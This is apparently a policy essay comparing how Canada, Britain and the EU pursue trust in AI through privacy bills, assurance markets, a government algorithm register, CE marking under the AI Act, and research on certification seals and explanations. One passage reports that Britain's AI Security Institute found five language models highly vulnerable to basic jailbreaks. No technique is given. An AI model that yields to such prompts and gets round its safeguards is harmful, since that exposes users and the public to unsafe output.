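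Supporters of the ban compare it to taking a product off the market until it is safe. Geist objects that the product stays on the market and that everyone, including adults, has to prove their age to use it. He would put safety standards in the law first and restrict young people's access only to platforms that failed to meet them. Emily Laidlaw of the University of Calgary made a more modest proposal to the same committee. According to MediaPolicy.ca, she advised delaying the ban until the Commission can examine safety plans, and listing in the law what those plans must cover, such as addictive design and the systems that recommend content.

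By 5 December 2026 the committee had one day of public testimony left, with amendments to follow in the new year.

### The privacy bill

Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, introduced Bill C-36 on 15 June 2026. The bill is the government's third attempt in six years to reform the privacy law for private companies, according to *Bill C-36* (2026) by the law firm Fasken. Gowling WLG, another law firm, says Solomon presented the bill as a foundation for public trust. Penalties could reach C$10 million or 3% of a company's global revenue (Rijo, *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*, 2026).

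Under the bill's main provision on AI, companies would have to give people an explanation when using automated systems for predictions, recommendations or decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, according to the law firm WeirFoulds. Companies would also have to describe in their privacy policies, in general terms, how they use such systems.

This could help someone who was refused a loan because the bank recorded the wrong income. It would be less useful for finding out whether the bank's system refuses too many good applicants, because each applicant would see only their own decision. A regulator or researcher would need results for thousands of applicants to find that out.

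Enforcement may take years to begin. The bill would move responsibility for private companies from the Privacy Commissioner to the planned digital safety regulator, which *Canada's Digital Super-Regulator* (Geist, 2026) describes as overloaded. Because the regulator will take years to establish, Geist estimates that the bill will in effect update the law for 2030 or later, not 2027. If the government meets its adoption target, many businesses will already be using AI by then.

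The bill had also made little progress. The Parliament of Canada's page on *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026) listed no debate at second reading by late July, and in September the bill's passage still depended on the autumn session. The government is separately reviewing the law governing its own use of personal data. CPA Ontario, an accountants' body, expects the results in the winter of 2026–27.

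Another bill, C-22, makes the promise of privacy less convincing. It would require communications companies to keep metadata, meaning records about communications rather than their contents, and a committee was reviewing it on the day the government released the strategy. Geist wrote that a government pressing for this could not credibly claim that privacy was a priority. Geist (2026) reports in *Doubling Down on Metadata* that in late November a Senate committee required the bill's powers to be used in a "necessary and proportionate" way, but rejected a proposal to make companies keep only the metadata they already collect. Canadians who trust the government less with their data because of Bill C-22 would be responding to evidence, not to a lack of information.

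### Feeling safe and being protected

Cofone, who teaches law at Oxford, argues that the strategy's protections are there to make Canadians feel safe enough to use AI. By his account, the government wants adoption and sees distrust as the obstacle, so by its own reasoning a safeguard succeeds once people feel safe. A safeguard that protects people will usually reassure them too, but the two aims diverge when real protection would slow down something harmful but profitable. Cofone thinks protections designed to reassure will fail in those cases, even if the government sincerely believes in them.

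Cofone's main example is surveillance pricing, in which a company works out how much a customer is willing to pay and charges accordingly. Bill C-36 gives the new regulator power over this practice. But a company may need little information about a particular customer, because it can predict what they will pay from how many similar people behave. A customer who refuses to share personal data could still face a higher price, so Cofone wants the law to limit what companies may do with such predictions.

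Cofone judges a safeguard by whether it limits what a company may do, as well as telling users what it does. The certificate and the watermark fail this test, and so do Bill C-36's rules on automated decisions, which require a lender to explain a decision but, on his reading, do not restrict what the system may decide. He accepts that the strategy offers some real remedies, for example against deepfakes. But the two bills address particular harms and set no minimum standard for AI in general. An earlier bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, might have set one, but it died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

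This test is too strict for products that people choose. If the safety institute reported that a popular chatbot often gave dangerous medical advice, many users might switch to another, and its maker would have a reason to fix it, even though the institute could not ban it. Cofone's argument is much stronger for the systems Knowles and Richards were concerned with, which a bank, employer or hospital applies to people who cannot refuse them.

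Geist thinks the government was right to abandon a broad law like the European Union's AI Act, but he finds the lack of clear transparency rules hard to understand. He would require companies to disclose where they use AI, which works they used to train it, and what demands governments and police make for users' data. Bill C-36, which came 11 days after the strategy, partly addresses disclosure of where AI is used. Disclosing training works would mainly help writers and artists, and would do little to help a patient judge whether a medical chatbot is reliable.

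Geist considers transparency the most practical basis for regulating AI, whereas Cofone thinks the government offers disclosure in place of limits. Both may be partly right, because disclosure is most useful when someone can act on it. Few people will read a company's account of its automated decisions, but a journalist or regulator might use it to find a system worth investigating. If the regulator has no power to act on unreliable systems, the investigation may lead only to bad publicity.

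The government can answer Cofone that it describes safety as "the most fundamental form of trust" and writes that building reliable AI requires "a safety-first approach grounded in law". On this view, people distrust AI because some of it is dangerous, and the government can earn their trust by removing the danger. The protection can be real even though the government wants more adoption, just as Hardin's mechanic can do a good repair because he wants the customer to return.

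But the mechanic has a reason to do good work only if the customer can tell whether the car is fixed. Similarly, wanting Canadians' trust would give the government a reason to protect them if they could see which protections had failed. They could see this if the institute published bad results or the Commission announced which plans it had rejected. A certificate wouldn't show them these failures if refusals went unpublished, and the government could gain their trust without protecting them.

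### Literacy as a cure for distrust

Many objections to AI do not come from ignorance. In the strategy's foreword, Solomon writes that AI "raises hard questions about job security, privacy, sustainability, sovereignty, and trust". A translator who expects to lose her job to a chatbot may be right, and a course on how chatbots work will not reassure her. Yet the government treats low literacy and low trust as linked problems, which suggests that Canadians would trust AI more if they understood it better.

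The government also reports, as a sign of cautious or sceptical public opinion, that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity. Yet it praises LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, one of the country's most eminent AI researchers, to develop safer AI that could oversee the systems deployed by leading companies. People can know a great deal about advanced AI and still be concerned about it.

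The government bases its diagnosis on the Melbourne–KPMG study, in which literacy had a much weaker link with trust than confidence in safeguards and institutions did. The study therefore gives little reason to expect much from literacy. Even if the government wanted only to raise trust scores, better enforcement would look more promising than more courses.

The government's definition of literacy goes beyond persuasion, however. It includes being able to recognise AI, "judge its outputs" and decide for oneself where it belongs in one's life. The skills listed include spotting bias, misinformation, privacy risks and unsafe uses. Someone who learned these skills might trust some systems less, or decide not to use AI for certain tasks. If those systems were unreliable, the course would have worked, even if it lowered Canada's rank.

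Other parts of the programme are more directly about using AI. The government wants courses to give people confidence in using AI tools, and it plans to ensure that every post-secondary student has access to "trusted AI agents". It doesn't explain how it will decide which agents deserve trust. It also plans an "AI Literacy and Adoption Assessment tool" to help smaller businesses find uses for AI. Practice with AI can teach people about its errors, but it can also get them used to accepting its answers.

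The numerical goals count the students and teachers reached, so they do not distinguish between these outcomes. The mixed results for trained employees in the Melbourne–KPMG study suggest that attendance is a poor measure. It would be better to give people a mix of correct and incorrect AI answers before and after a course, and record which they accept. The course would have improved their judgement if they accepted more of the correct answers and fewer of the incorrect ones afterwards.

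## Britain's AI assurance programme and register of government algorithms

In *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a British government advisory body, called for "justified trust" in AI. This was a better aim than higher trust, and the CDEI proposed it more than four years before Canada published its strategy.

CDEI's definition is slightly looser than that of warranted trust. It requires only that a system is trustworthy and that people trust it, so trusting a trustworthy program because of its logo would count. But CDEI wanted the trust to come from evidence provided by AI assurance, which means testing, auditing and certifying AI systems to show others how they perform.

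CDEI wanted a market of private firms to do much of this work. It thought regulators alone could not keep up with demand, and that developers' assessments of their own products would often fail to convince anyone. It also saw a business opportunity, since Britain's cybersecurity industry employed 43,000 people and contributed nearly £4 billion to the economy in 2019. In the foreword to the shorter version of CDEI's roadmap, technology minister Chris Philp wrote of giving companies "the confidence to invest" as well as earning society's justified trust. According to Computer Weekly, the aim was to establish an assurance industry within five years, which would be December 2026.

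### How a test result should become trust

Suppose a hospital is considering software that looks for tumours in chest X-rays. The doctors cannot judge the code, and the company selling it has a reason to praise it. In CDEI's solution, which comes from accounting, the company, the hospital and an independent assessor agree on what to examine, such as the share of tumours the software misses, and on a standard, such as a maximum of 5%. The assessor gathers evidence, reaches a conclusion and reports it in terms the hospital can use. The hospital buys the software or turns it down, and patients who will never see the report rely on that choice. If the process works, the patients' trust is warranted, because the report would have been less favourable if the software were worse.

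Assurance can go wrong in several ways. If the company pays the assessor, both may prefer a pass. CDEI warned of "ethics washing", in which companies choose assurance services that help their reputation without addressing the real problems. It also pointed out that long-established systems of assurance can fail. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies were paid by the banks selling mortgage securities, and gave their top grade to securities that turned out to be nearly worthless.

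People who ask for a test have more reason to want a strict one when they would bear the loss, as an insurer does when it has to pay for software errors. techUK, Britain's technology trade association, reports in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* that investors now require assurance evidence and that insurers consider it when deciding what to cover.

CDEI thought universal performance thresholds were unlikely, because people disagree about acceptable risk and because a medical system must be more accurate than most others. It recommended starting with standards for measuring performance and for managing AI within a company. Compliance with a management standard is easier to check but gives the hospital less information, since a well-managed company can still sell software that misses tumours. Without any agreed standard, CDEI wrote, an AI "audit" is closer to advice and depends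 heavily on the auditor's judgement.

An accurate test can also measure the wrong thing. According to CDEI, most accidents involving software come from flawed requirements, not from errors in the code. The X-ray software might pass every test on adults and then fail when the hospital uses it on children. To catch this, the assessor needs to know how the hospital will use the product and have access to data and models that the company may regard as trade secrets.

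Finally, somebody has to publish the failed assessments. Suppose an assessor wrongly passes a bad product one time in five. A company that tries three such assessors, whose mistakes are independent, has a 49% chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.8³). If it publishes only the pass, the hospital sees what looks like a single successful test. CDEI recognised a related danger, that organisations might offer people empty explanations "to psychologically soothe" them, which is reassurance in the sense used here.

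### From the 2025 roadmap to the 2026 consortium

By September 2025, Britain had more than 524 AI assurance companies, according to *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) from DSIT, the science and technology department. DSIT estimated that they had added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024 and could add over £18.8 billion by 2035, but it described the quality of their products and services as "currently unclear".

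UKAS, the national body that checks certifiers, had not accredited any of the organisations that issued certificates of competence in AI assurance. DSIT also cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could themselves cause harm. Independent assessors made up only a small part of the market, and they often struggled to get the information they needed from the companies they assessed.

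DSIT considered certifying individual assessors, certifying the methods they use, or accrediting their firms. It decided to start with individuals because it thought the market and its technical standards were too immature for the other two options. A consortium would spend its first year on a voluntary code of ethics, a list of the skills assessors need and a survey of the information they require. Professional certification or registration might follow. The plan does not include certifying AI products.

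Better assessors are worth having. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* argues that even a rigorous evaluation may achieve little if people doubt the assessor's impartiality or competence. In time a professional body might expel bad assessors, as a medical regulator can strike off a doctor. But a voluntary code will have the least effect on the assessors who most need one, and it doesn't change who pays them. None of the actions DSIT announced would require a company to publish a bad result.

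DSIT also announced an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund to develop new ways of finding and reducing the risks of highly capable AI, and planned to open the first round in spring 2026. The fund equals about 1% of the AI assurance market's estimated value in 2024, but a small research fund can still matter when private investors have little reason to pay for new tests. DSIT said it would also consider using the fund for pilots at the government's AI adoption hubs.

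The government launched the consortium in June 2026 with BCS, the professional body for information technology, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026). BCS leads work to create a profession. The National Physical Laboratory, which specialises in measurement, and the government's AI Security Institute lead on measurement and innovation, while techUK runs an industry advisory group. Many of techUK's members make or sell the kinds of systems that assessors will examine, so they know a lot about those systems but also have an interest in lenient rules.

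Six months before CDEI's five years ran out, the government was starting work on a code of ethics. UKAS had made some progress. After the 2025 roadmap appeared, it reported that it was developing accreditation for bodies that certify how companies manage AI. Standards for AI management are the kind that give the hospital the least information.

A good reason for going slowly is that certifying something without an agreed standard can give people false confidence, as CDEI had warned. But companies can buy assurance and advertise it before standards exist, and DSIT has forecast the size of the assurance market but not how many faulty systems assurance should catch.

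### The register of government algorithms

The government has given itself one duty that outsiders can check. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, introduced in November 2021, public bodies publish records of the algorithmic tools they use in decisions that affect people. Publication was voluntary at first, but in February 2024 the government announced that it would become a requirement for central departments.

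In each record, the organisation explains how and why it uses a tool. According to Computer Weekly's *Latest list of AI in government decision-making published*, the records also cover the underlying technology, the training data, how risks are managed and the role of trained staff. The organisation writes the record itself and could comply by describing an unreliable tool fully and honestly, so the register does not verify that the tools are reliable. But people need to know about a system before they can challenge it, and journalists and researchers can use the records to decide what to investigate.

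The duty applies to all government departments, and to arm's-length bodies (public organisations that ministers do not run directly) if they provide frontline services or deal with the public, according to the Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*. The government only encourages the rest of the public sector, such as local councils, to take part. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* allows organisations to withhold information that might harm law enforcement, health and safety or commercial interests, or help people cheat the system. These exceptions are reasonable, but some of the tools people would most like to know about are used by the police or supplied by private companies.

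Because the register is public, anyone can count the records. Computer Weekly reported an early count by the National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament. Later counts appear in the Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025), the official Data in Government blog post *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), and Tesseract Academy's privately compiled *Algorithmic transparency corpus*.

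| Date of count | Published records |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | 7 |
| January 2025 | 33 |
| May 2025 | 59 |
| Newest count (undated) | 136, from 73 public bodies |

In the audit office's survey, eight of 32 organisations said they always or usually complied with the standard. At the time, the whole register held seven records. Some of the eight may have had no tools that needed a record. Still, the comparison is a reason to count records rather than ask officials whether they comply.

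The Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who scrutinise government spending, concluded in March 2025 that slow progress on transparency and standards was putting public trust at risk, and that DSIT had to do more to show that its checks on high-risk AI were robust. DSIT agreed that departments should publish more records and acknowledged that it had more to do to be "demonstrably trustworthy". The committee asked DSIT to report back within six months on how far departments were complying.

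The committee also found problems that openness would not fix. AI needs good data, but DSIT admitted that government data is too often poor and locked in outdated computer systems. An AI tool built on such data could make bad decisions even if the department published a thorough record of it. Of the 72 highest-risk old systems that the government had promised to deal with, 21 still had no funding for repairs.

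The government accepted the committee's recommendation in HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2025). It aimed to publish records by the end of 2025 for every tool that the standard covered and departments had identified by March. This left out any tool that departments had overlooked or had started using since March, as well as arm's-length bodies, many of which are also subject to the duty. The UK government's *Working in the open* nevertheless describes this milestone as giving "a full picture" of how central government services use data and algorithms.

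The government also began checking compliance when departments asked to spend more than certain amounts on AI. This is useful because it gives departments that want the money a reason to write their records. The government had learned that an order alone was not enough. In the Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom digital governance story*, Elena Hess-Rheingans, the official responsible for getting departments to adopt the standard, explained that teams that agreed in a meeting would not necessarily send in their records. Spending checks will have less effect on tools that departments already own or can buy cheaply.

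The register has 136 records, more than twice its total in May 2025. But nobody outside government can tell what share of the tools in use it covers, since there is no independent list of them. An auditor could estimate the share by taking a random sample of government software contracts, checking which ones involved tools covered by the standard, and counting how many of those had a record.

The government promised the committee that it would study how effective the records were "at strengthening public trust". A better study would test whether the records are accurate and whether readers can use them to tell good tools from bad ones.

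### Adoption and the AI Security Institute

The government wants Britain to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country, and to train 10 million workers in AI skills by 2030. It has no similar target for the number of AI systems tested by then.

The Public Accounts Committee cited the audit office's survey of 87 government bodies, in which 37% had deployed AI and 70% were piloting or planning it. But the committee found little evidence of successful use on a large scale. It also found no systematic way for departments to share what they learned from their trials, so one department may test a tool that another has already found works badly.

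The AI Security Institute is Britain's strongest source of independent evidence about AI. The government created it in 2023 from a taskforce with an initial budget of £100 million. It employs technical experts and can test leading models before their release when companies give it access. In May 2024 it published tests of five large language models and reported that all of them remained highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. The tests were verification in the sense that the models could fail them. But the institute did not name the models, so the public had reason to be wary of such models in general without being able to tell which were worse.

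The institute's work also covers only a small part of the problem. DSIT explained in the 2025 roadmap that the institute concentrates on security risks from advanced AI, not on assurance for every stage at which companies build and use it. The institute might discover that a chatbot can help with a cyberattack, but it would not normally discover that a council's software was rejecting valid applications for housing support. The council, its regulators and any assessor it hires have to find such errors, with far fewer experts.

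### Users, non-users and the Tony Blair Institute

The Tony Blair Institute, the policy organisation founded by the former prime minister, argues that low trust could slow the government's plans. *What the UK Thinks About AI* (2025), its report with the polling company Ipsos, presents a survey of 3,727 adults from a randomly recruited panel. Of those surveyed, 39% saw AI mainly as a risk to the economy and 20% mainly as an opportunity. Lack of trust in AI's output was the most common barrier to using generative AI, cited by 38%.

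Many regular users of AI also worry about the accuracy of its answers, so that 38% should not be read as the share of people who avoid AI because they distrust it. Younger people cited lack of trust more often than older people, although they were more positive about AI overall. The institute suggests that younger people know AI's limitations and work around them, which is close to what a sensible government should want.

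Among people in work, 56% of those who had not used generative AI in the past year saw it as a risk to society, compared with 26% of those who used it at work at least once a week. Regular use is also associated with optimism in the institute's statistical model, which accounts for age, gender, education, income, occupation and ethnicity.

In the survey, workers who had tried AI feared it less than those who hadn't. This gap could exist even if trying AI changed nobody's mind, because workers who were already worried may have avoided it. People whose jobs suit AI may also use it more and expect to gain from it. The Tony Blair Institute acknowledges that the relationship may be circular and warns that its results don't show what effect any policy would have, but it still cites the gap in support of public events where people can see AI at work.

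Even if using AI makes people more positive about it, their trust may not be warranted. Someone may like a chatbot because it is quick and polite, and never notice its mistakes.

The question also covered AI's effect on society, and people learn little about that by drafting emails with AI. The institute distinguishes AI that people choose to use from AI that others apply to them, for instance when they claim benefits or apply for a job. Experience with the first kind is poor evidence about the second. An experiment that varied the tools' reliability would show more than this survey can.

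The institute's recommendations are better than this use of the survey suggests. It wants trust to be justified, and writes that marketing and persuasion alone cannot produce such trust. It calls for more money and technical staff for regulators, since it considers the £10 million allocated so far too little, and supports independent auditing and certification of high-risk uses. It would train workers to use AI, check its output and recognise its common errors.

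Its advice on communication is weaker. The institute wants ministers to talk about benefits people can see, such as earlier medical appointments, and to begin with uses that are already popular. This is fair if the benefits are real, and the institute insists that credible evidence support the message. But it also hopes that good experiences with systems such as appointment booking will improve attitudes to AI more broadly, though a reliable booking system gives patients no reason to trust software that looks for welfare fraud.

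The institute also wants departments to describe how each service would run without AI, "emphasising" the extra resources needed and the poorer results. An honest comparison would sometimes favour the service without AI. The institute wants the government to celebrate British successes, including the NHS partnerships of Babylon Health, which offered online appointments and an AI symptom checker but had collapsed two years before the paper came out.

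The institute's proposal for evaluation would help prevent such mistakes. It wants departments to run small trials of AI systems with varied users, including people developers often leave out of early tests. Departments would then publish what worked, what did not and how the results compared with their predictions for every system they deploy. The institute would judge each system against the service it replaces, since officials make mistakes too. The government could publish these reports in its existing transparency register, where citizens could learn whether a tool works as well as that it exists.

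## Certification marks for AI in the European Union and in experiments

A certification mark summarises an assessment in an easily recognised symbol. High-risk AI systems in the European Union will carry the letters CE, which already appear on toys, lifts and medical devices. For most of the sensitive uses that the law lists, the company that sells the system will have assessed it itself.

The EU identified much the same problem as Canada. In a February 2020 White Paper, the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, named lack of trust as a main factor holding back the use of AI and called for an "ecosystem of trust" based on regulation. It proposed compulsory checks on high-risk systems before sale and a voluntary quality label for the rest. The AI Act of 2024 includes the checks but not the label. Its first article, which appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by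 the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), combines the aims of promoting the uptake of trustworthy AI and protecting health, safety and fundamental rights.

### Who assesses a high-risk system

An AI system can count as high-risk in two ways. The Act lists sensitive uses, such as recognising people by their faces, marking exams, ranking job applicants and deciding who gets credit or welfare benefits. It also covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, if EU product law already requires an outside body to assess that product. Many medical devices fall into this group.

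A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, will have to reduce the product's risks, use suitable training data, document how the system works, let people oversee it and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. The company then carries out a conformity assessment to show that the product meets these requirements. If it concludes that the product does, it signs a declaration saying so and adds the CE mark.

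The European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out who does the assessment. In the table, "provider" means the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name, and "notified body" means a testing organisation that a national authority has approved to do assessments.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems that fully follow official standards | The provider, or a notified body if the provider prefers |
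| Other biometric systems | A notified body |
| Systems for infrastructure, education, employment, credit, welfare, policing, migration and justice | The provider |
| AI in products such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the law on that product requires |

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 but kept this division. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems may need assessment by a notified body. Makers of some physical products can also avoid outside assessment by following official standards.

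The European Commission's *Recital 125* explains that outside assessment is limited, at least at first, because professional certifiers have experience of product safety and AI poses different risks. This is a fair concern, since an inexperienced assessor may approve bad systems, and its approval would carry more authority than the seller's. The Commission can later require assessment by notified bodies for the other listed uses, and must consider how well self-assessment has worked. But it will struggle to judge that unless inspectors check many self-assessed systems.

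*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) identifies a further weakness. After approving a system, a notified body must keep checking how the provider manages quality, and it can test the system again. A provider that assesses itself has to assess its quality management only once. It must still monitor its product after sale, but no outside assessor checks that it does so. This matters for a hiring tool that keeps learning from recruiters' choices, because it could become biased within months of passing its assessment.

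Jacobs and colleagues also found a gap in the Act's definition of high risk. Most custom-made medical devices need no outside assessment, even those that medical law classes as high-risk, so the Act's high-risk requirements do not apply to AI in them. All four researchers work for Germany's national accreditation body, which approves certifiers and might gain from more outside assessment, but readers can check this claim against the law.

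The Act defines the CE mark as the provider's own indication that its system meets the requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 48* page, the mark also includes the identification number of the notified body, if one was responsible for the assessment. A buyer who knows this can tell an outside assessment from a self-assessment, but few members of the public are likely to know it.

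A self-assessment can still be informative if companies risk punishment for a false one. Tax offices rely on people to declare their own income, and most do so partly because an audit could expose a lie. If a proper assessment costs €300,000 and the fine for skipping it is €15 million, a company that cares only about money would skip it when the chance of being caught is below 2%. With a fine of €1 million, it would skip the assessment at any chance below 30%. The value of a self-awarded mark depends on how often national authorities inspect and how heavily they fine, and a buyer cannot see either on the product.

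### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

The high-risk requirements were due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026 and to products from August 2027. The amendment postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the original deadlines.

The European Union said it postponed the rules mainly because the technical standards, the official guidance and many of the national enforcement authorities were late, and because keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs by more than lawmakers thought justified.

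The lack of standards is a good reason to delay a mark. Without standards, the company selling the hiring software would have to decide for itself what level of accuracy was appropriate, and then judge whether its product had reached it. Buyers would see the same CE mark whether the company had been strict or lenient. Providers of biometric systems must instead use a notified body when standards are lacking, but that is little help where a country has not yet approved any.

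The delay also leaves people without protections that lawmakers had considered necessary. In a joint opinion on the proposal, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national privacy regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, supported making the Act easier to apply, but not at the expense of fundamental rights (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). According to Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, they worried about the effect of the delay while AI was changing so fast, and repeated an earlier objection to exempting systems already on the market. In EDRi's *Open Letter* (2026), 41 organisations and experts asked lawmakers to reject the amendment, arguing that it went far beyond the technical changes the Commission had promised.

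The exemption for older systems may matter more than the delay. A provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the new rules apply can keep selling the same model without additional certification, as long as the design does not change significantly. An employer in 2029 might therefore choose between a new hiring tool that has gone through the assessment and an old one that has not. The exemption also gives companies a reason to release products before the deadline and to put off improvements that would count as a significant change.

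The EU's public register of high-risk systems is also delayed, and Henning (2026) reported in *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027* that the Commission would not set it up until the second half of 2027. This delay is harder to defend than the delay to the mark, because a company does not need a technical standard for accuracy to state that it sells software for ranking job applicants. In *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC had urged lawmakers to keep the registration duties. Lawmakers did keep a simplified entry for systems in the listed areas that providers consider too harmless to count as high-risk. These entries may prove especially useful, because a provider can avoid the whole assessment by making that claim.

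The amendment also loosened the Act's rule on AI literacy. Companies that provide or use AI previously had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate. They must now take measures to support AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level. Like Canada's count of students reached, the new rule gives credit for holding a course, regardless of what people learn from it.

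### Trustworthiness and acceptable risk

Some critics think the Act rests on a mistake that full compliance wouldn't fix. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, argue that the EU treats an AI system as trustworthy if its risks are acceptable. After reviewing research on trust in institutions and in government AI, they call this view of trust "simplistic" and accuse the EU of overselling what its law can do.

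Suppose, for example, that software for detecting welfare fraud checks 10,000 claims, finds 300 frauds and wrongly flags 100 honest claimants. A minister may reasonably find that risk acceptable, because the savings are large and officials can correct most of the errors. An honest claimant may still have no reason to trust the software, because she gets little of the savings, could lose her rent money for a month and cannot take her claim elsewhere. Under the Act, the provider judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, although the claimant bears it.

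Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt are especially concerned about government use of AI and want regulators to take a more participatory approach, according to The Regulatory Review's *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?* (2023). In an earlier version of their paper (2022), they warned that people's trust might not match how trustworthy the systems in use are. A CE mark could contribute to this mismatch if people read it as a promise that a system will treat them well, when it means only that the provider considers the legal requirements met.

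The EU has a good reply to part of this criticism. No system is free of errors, so anyone who calls one trustworthy has to decide how many errors are too many. In the earlier worked example, the threshold for relying on a service was itself a test of acceptable risk, and it rose with L, the harm done by a bad service. But the threshold depends on whose losses are counted in L. A wrongly flagged claim may take an hour of an official's time, so L is small for the ministry, but it may be large for the claimant. The criticism is therefore strongest where one party sets the threshold and another is harmed by the errors.

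The EU could also reply that it never set out to change how people feel. *Beyond trustworthy AI* points out that the Act has no explicit policy goal for human trust. If better data and human oversight reduce the number of honest people the software wrongly flags, the law has done some good even if surveys don't show it. But the Commission presented its plans in 2020 as a way to overcome distrust, which makes this reply less convincing. Still, the Act has an advantage over a trust target because a provider cannot comply with it by making people feel better.

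### Adverse selection in voluntary labels

The CE mark is compulsory for high-risk systems, so both good and bad providers will have to carry it. Voluntary labels, such as the one the Commission proposed in 2020 and apparently Canada's planned certificate, have a problem economists call adverse selection. A well-known shop gains little from a seal of approval because its customers already trust it, but a website that plans to sell its visitors' email addresses may gain a lot, since few people would register without some reassurance. If the seal is cheap and the checks are weak, the least deserving sites may be the keenest to get it.

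Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether this had happened to TRUSTe, then the best-known privacy seal on the web. He measured the trustworthiness of about half a million popular websites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites automatically. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a new email address and counted the junk mail that arrived. It also installed the sites' downloadable programs on separate virtual computers and scanned for spyware.

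| | Sites with the seal | Untrustworthy | Sites without the seal | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 50 (5.4%) | 528,457 | 13,148 (2.5%) |
| BBBOnLine | 287 | 3 (1.0%) | 529,094 | 13,196 (2.5%) |

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. TRUSTe's seal appeared on about 0.17% of trustworthy sites and 0.38% of untrustworthy ones, so a visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it less on seeing the seal.

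Sites with the seal tended to be more complex, which gave SiteAdvisor more ways to fault them. Edelman therefore looked only at sites that offered downloads or asked for email addresses. The link between the seal and untrustworthiness was weaker among these sites but still statistically significant. A more serious limitation is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe judged different things. A site could send hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules, which mainly concerned privacy policies. Edelman argues that users took the seal as a sign of general good conduct, so SiteAdvisor's tests came closer to what they cared about. He disclosed that he was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

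TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the findings, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both claims could be true without contradicting the study, because a certifier can reject 12% of applicants and still certify an unusually bad group. TRUSTe was much less strict with existing members. It had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 led it to require a change from a member.

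Edelman suggests that a misleading seal can survive if users learn slowly, or not at all, that it is unreliable. In theory, users who learned this would ignore the seal, and companies would stop paying up to $7,999 a year for it. TRUSTe began with reputable companies, and later members could benefit from the reputation those companies had given it. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later tests. By January 2006, 3.4% of the 1,554 certified sites were. These figures are only suggestive, because Edelman had to assume that sites had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them.

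BBBOnLine, a rival seal from a long-established network of business bureaus, did better. It required applicants to join a local bureau and examined them in more detail, whereas TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves. Three of BBBOnLine's 287 members were untrustworthy, compared with the seven or so expected if they had been no better than other sites. That difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that BBBOnLine attracted the worst sites.

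### Experiments with labels, explanations and disclosure

A label can raise trust even if it is inaccurate. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed another 302, a sample that matched census data. Respondents were more willing to trust and use AI that carried a certification label, especially when the stakes were high. The interviews suggested that labels could ease worries about privacy more readily than worries about how well a system performs. The study shows that people respond to labels, but not that labels improve their judgement. Testing that would require labelling some bad systems and giving participants a chance to respond to the difference.

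The wording of a label may matter less than its presence. *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024) compared two descriptions of AI for cars. Calling the AI "trustworthy" instead of "reliable" made people more likely to think it cared about their wellbeing, but made no other significant difference to their attitudes or acceptance. That belief is a poor reason to trust a car's software, so "reliable" seems the better word for a label.

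People seem to care who awards a label. In interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), many participants liked the idea of a central body, and one wanted a system in which "not everyone is allowed to make up their own label". Others minded self-certification less, as long as the result was correct. Some worried that technical measurements on a label would overwhelm or bore ordinary users. The CE mark avoids that problem by showing no measurements, but buyers cannot tell from it whether a product barely met the requirements or far exceeded them.

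Explanations seem more promising than labels because a user could in principle spot a bad argument, but in one study they made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, gave participants tasks such as judging whether a review was positive and answering questions from a law school entrance exam. Participants had help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were, and in some groups it explained its recommendations. People and the AI did better together than either did alone, but the explanations did not increase this gain.

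The effect resembles that of the reassurance campaign in the worked example. Suppose an AI gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and explanations raise acceptance of both from 70% to 80%. People then accept eight more right answers and two more wrong ones, but they are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

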